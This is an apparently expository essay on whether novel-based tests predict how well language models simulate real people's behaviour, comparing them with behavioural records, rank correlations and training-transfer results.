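- A character's decision is fixed on the page. A survey participant can change their mind, misread a question or be in a different mood.
- LifeChoice always has four options, whereas the number of options in a survey varies, and more options leave more room to change an answer.

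The rate at which people repeat their own answers isn't an upper limit on prediction accuracy either. Suppose someone answers yes to a question 80% of the time, depending on mood. Two of that person's answers will agree 68% of the time (0.80² + 0.20²), but a model that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time. A model predicting single answers can therefore exceed this rate without cheating, so testers should treat the rate only as a reference point.

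A realistic simulator should also change its answers about as often as people do. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) asked models repeated and reworded survey questions and concluded that greater consistency can make a model less like a human. Agnes makes her decision only once, so a book-based test can't show whether a model varies too little.

The graduates who read Kuaishou logs are a better comparison for the students who read novels, since both groups predicted someone else's behaviour from that person's history. The students were right nearly all the time, while the graduates averaged 56.11. The scoring methods differ too much to subtract one result from the other, and the graduates sometimes failed to find the relevant part of a long history. But the students may also have had an easier task because novelists explain what matters to a character, and nobody does this for the user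 of a video app.

### What the records leave out

| Test | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OmniBehavior | What 200 people did on one Chinese app | Motives, life away from the app, people in other countries |
| SimBench | How groups answered single questions | Personal histories, conversations, what people did afterwards |
| Park's study | Survey answers and game choices of 1,052 Americans | Conduct at home and at work, people outside the United States |

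Kuaishou's logs might show that a customer returned a coat, but not that she had just lost her job. Park's interviews explore people's lives, but the researchers could score the simulations only on surveys and games. SimBench covers far more countries than any book-based test, and 27.9% of its data comes from five rich English-speaking ones. But it uses English versions of the questions and leaves out many regions.

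None of these tests is a good source of rare and serious choices. SimBench includes moral dilemmas about life and death, but the participants knew that nobody would die. If one bookkeeper in 500 discovers a colleague's theft in a given year, a researcher following 1,000 bookkeepers for a year would record about two cases. Novels contain plenty of thefts, betrayals and confessions.

The records in OmniBehavior are also edited. Before releasing them, the researchers removed interactions that a model had flagged as harmful, such as hate speech and violence. This was a reasonable precaution, but it makes the users look better behaved than they were.

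### Villains and angry customers

Book-based tests and behavioural records have different gaps, but both suggest that models have trouble with unpleasant conduct. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had models play 800 characters in scenes from a large collection of literary role-play material. They chose 200 characters at each of four moral levels, as labelled by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another language model then deducted points each time speech or actions didn't fit the character.

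| Moral level | Average score for faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good people | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains, such as King Joffrey in *A Song of Ice and Fire* | 2.62 |

The largest drop comes between flawed people and egoists, so the difficulty seems to begin with selfishness rather than cruelty. Deceit was among the traits models portrayed worst. In one scene, the fairy queen Maeve tries to charm her way into a rival's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 turned it into a shouting match, while GLM-4.6, which had the best score for villains, had the two characters try to outwit each other. Popularity with users was a poor guide to how well a model played villains. Claude Opus 4.1 shared first place on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, but came fourteenth of eighteen in the villain ranking.

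Models simulating Kuaishou users drifted towards what OmniBehavior calls a positive average person. Real users responded to fewer than 10% of the things they saw with a like, purchase or similar action, and models such as Gemini 3 Flash overestimated this engagement by 40% to 60%. Real customers often wrote angrily to customer service, while simulated ones were polite and mostly neutral or cheerful. The simulated users were also too alike. A real user's behaviour varied over time about 0.29 times as much as behaviour varied between users. For simulated users the ratio was between 0.7 and 0.87, which means the differences between users were only slightly larger than the variation in a single user's behaviour.

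Because novelists and app users are such different sources of evidence, failures on both are more likely to come from the models. Failures only on fictional villains might mean that novelists write villains unrealistically, and failures only on Kuaishou might reflect something peculiar to shopping on a video app. SimBench adds a third source, since even the best models often did worse than an equal split across the answer options on questions about Machiavellianism, the tendency to manipulate others for personal gain. Book-based tests therefore look useful for detecting this fault.

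However, the models made Maeve too hostile but the customers too friendly. Models may find quiet, calculated selfishness harder to portray than open anger in a fantasy scene, and the reverse may be true in an ordinary complaint. Language models also judged the portrayals in the villain study and rated the customers' emotions, so some of the agreement could come from biases the judges share. The findings about likes and sameness are less open to this problem because they rest on counts.

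Yi and colleagues attribute the drop to safety training, which teaches models to be honest and harmless. This is plausible, but they didn't compare the same models before and after that training. Testers can detect the problem without knowing its cause by reporting scores separately for each moral level. An overall average would hide it, because villains make up only 2.6% of the characters in the full collection. The size of the drop also has no direct practical meaning. For example, an airline couldn't use the fall from 3.21 to 2.62 to estimate how many complaints its simulated customers will fail to make.

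### Ranking the same models on both tests

A claim of behavioural realism requires much more than detecting one fault. The decisive check is to give many models both a book-based test and a test based on behavioural records, and see whether the two tests rank the models in the same order. The following ranks are invented.

| Model | Rank on the novels | Rank on the records | Difference | Difference squared |
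|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one reverses the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. With *n* models and no ties, it is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 10, so the correlation is 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. With only five models, this apparently moderate agreement could be due to chance. Of the 120 possible orders, 27 would give a correlation of 0.5 or more, so a test that ranked the models at random would do at least this well more than a fifth of the time. The correlation is also sensitive to small changes in the records. If B and D, which are next to each other on the records, changed places there, it would rise to 0.7, and a difference of a point or two in their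 scores could be enough to do that.

With five models, the 95% margin around a correlation of 0.5 runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.96. It narrows to about 0.1 to 0.8 with 20 models and about 0.25 to 0.7 with 50. Even these ranges assume that the models are independent, but five versions of Claude, for example, share much of their training and probably make similar mistakes. A tester should therefore include models from many developers and calculate the margin by model family, as with questions from one book.

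The tester must also choose the right record before seeing the results. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on economic games and personality surveys, scoring both how well they predicted individuals and how well they reproduced the spread of a population's answers. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked third for individuals but ninth for populations. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, ranked eighteenth for individuals and second for populations. The leading general-purpose models' answers varied only 0.53 to 0.70 times as much as people's, compared with 0.93 times for Centaur.

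*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) found something similar when it compared six simulated users with 351 real sessions. The simulator that ranked first at reproducing individual sessions ranked fifth at resembling the whole population of users. The rank correlation between the two measures is about −0.25, though six simulators are too few to show that the measures conflict. A tester should therefore compare a book-based score with whichever kind of record matches the claim being tested.

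### Removing general ability first

Suppose the tester ranks 50 models and finds a correlation of 0.85 between their scores on novels and their scores on records. This might not show that the novel-based scores measure how well models simulate people. Stronger models read long texts more carefully, know more and follow instructions better, which helps on almost any test. Even a mathematics exam, which doesn't test human simulation, might rank the models in much the same order as the records do.

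Hu and colleagues found that SimBench scores had a correlation of 0.939 with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam of academic knowledge and reasoning. That estimate is uncertain because it comes from only eight models, and the plausible range is about 0.69 to 0.99. It was also the highest of five correlations, and the one for advanced mathematics was only 0.48. But if 0.939 is roughly right, MMLU-Pro predicts SimBench scores so well that a book-based test could add little to that prediction.

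A partial correlation estimates what remains once both tests' relation to a third has been removed. If *b* is the book-based test, *s* is SimBench and *k* is the knowledge exam, it is

(*r*<sub>bs</sub> − *r*<sub>bk</sub> × *r*<sub>sk</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>bk</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>sk</sub>²))

Suppose the book-based test has a correlation of 0.90 with the knowledge exam and 0.85 with SimBench. Given the correlation of 0.939 between the exam and SimBench, the numerator of the partial correlation is 0.85 − 0.90 × 0.939, or about 0.005, and the partial correlation is about 0.03. General ability alone would produce a correlation of almost exactly 0.85. If the book-based test's correlation with SimBench were 0.92 instead, the partial correlation would be about 0.5, and the test would add useful information beyond general ability.

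The calculation is sensitive to small changes, so it needs many models and precise scores. Raising one figure from 0.85 to 0.92 changed the result from almost nothing to a substantial amount. A simpler method is to compare only models with similar results on the knowledge exam. If those that do better on novels also do better on records, general ability can't easily explain it. The relation between knowledge and simulation may also have changed since 2025, because the frontier models compared with Chiron reproduced experimental results less accurately than a smaller model did.

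### What the 2026 studies report

Three large studies from 2026 come close to making this comparison, but none reports a correlation between book-based scores and records of real behaviour. Sun and colleagues included LifeChoice among ten tasks, and Zhou and colleagues included LifeChoice and BehaviorChain among the 23 tasks in OdysSim. The third, BehaviorBench, contains no book-based task.

The OdysSim scores allow a rough calculation. One OdysSim task, SocSci210, uses the responses of real participants in social-science experiments. The table shows the scores of the six commercial models that were evaluated on all three tests.

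| Model | LifeChoice | BehaviorChain | SocSci210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92 | 96 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91 | 95 | 77.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84 | 92 | 78.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 79 | 85 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 72 | 72 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 64 | 38 | 74.3 |

The two book-based tests rank the six models identically, and their rank correlation with SocSci210 is about 0.75. This is mildly encouraging, but the SocSci210 scores are all within four points of each other, and each test used at most 100 questions per model. The models' general ability could also explain the correlation. Social-R1 and ParaToMi, which test reasoning about other people's minds, correlate with SocSci210 at about 0.87 and 0.70 across the same models. So these results are no evidence that book-based tests predict real responses better than reasoning tests do.

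The result also depends on which record of real behaviour is used. OdysSim includes another task, Humanual-Chat, which tests how well models reproduce the chat messages of real users. Its rank correlation with LifeChoice is −0.09. A researcher who saw both results before choosing which to report could pick the one that supported their argument.

A score of 96% on BehaviorChain also looks too high, since some of its questions are about actions that no reader could predict. The most likely explanations are leaks and memorised books, and both would weaken any relation between BehaviorChain scores and real behaviour.

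### Whether training on books carries over

If novels teach a model something true about people, training on them should improve its predictions of real behaviour. None of the three studies isolates this effect. Sun and colleagues trained a model whose LifeChoice score rose from 67% to 80%, and which also became much better at imitating real users' messages. But they trained it on examples from all ten tasks at once, including the one on users' messages, so its improvement at imitating users may not have come from the novels.

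The results for OSim-8B, the final OdysSim model, give some reason to doubt that book-based scores predict accuracy on real behaviour. OSim-8B scored 94% on BehaviorChain, compared with 41% for Qwen3-8B, the ordinary chat model of the same size. On SocSci210 it led by only 1.5 points (75.1 to 73.6), although its training had included examples from both tasks. Huang and colleagues also tested how well OSim-8B could predict a person's missing survey answer from their other answers. It was right 37.8% of the time, compared with 37.2% for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model half its size, and 49.0% for Claude Opus 5. Its lead over Qwen3-4B was clearer, 29.4% to 24.3%, when both models were given only a person's demographics.

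A model can thus come close to the top score on a book-based test and still be mediocre at predicting real people's answers. Testers therefore shouldn't use BehaviorChain to compare models trained for its kind of question with models that weren't. The result doesn't show that training on novels is useless, because OSim-8B learned from many other sources and the surveys have little to do with a character's decisions.

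CoSER-8B, a model trained mainly on literary role-play, scored just 21.0 on SocSci210 and 8% on BehaviorChain, where guessing would give about 25%. It had probably lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions in the required form, so its low scores are poor measures of what it had learned about people and weak evidence against carry-over.

Zhou and colleagues also trained copies of a very small model, each on one of five kinds of material. One kind combined role-play, personas and teaching. Each copy was best at predicting the kind of text it was trained on. On the other kinds, its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, was typically 1.5 to 2.7 times that of the copy trained on that kind. So what a model learns from role-play seems to carry over only partly, at least for predicting text. But the role-play material wasn't all literary, and predicting how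 a sentence continues is not the same as predicting what someone will do.

A direct experiment would train three copies of one model. The first would train on characters' decisions from novels, and the second on the same questions with the correct answers shuffled, so that it learned the format but nothing about the characters. The third would train on an equal amount of non-fiction that doesn't describe people's choices. All three would then predict the same records of real behaviour, including some from situations common in novels. If the first copy did better than both of the others, the novels would have taught it something about real people. Repeating the experiment with several models would show whether the result depended on the choice of model.
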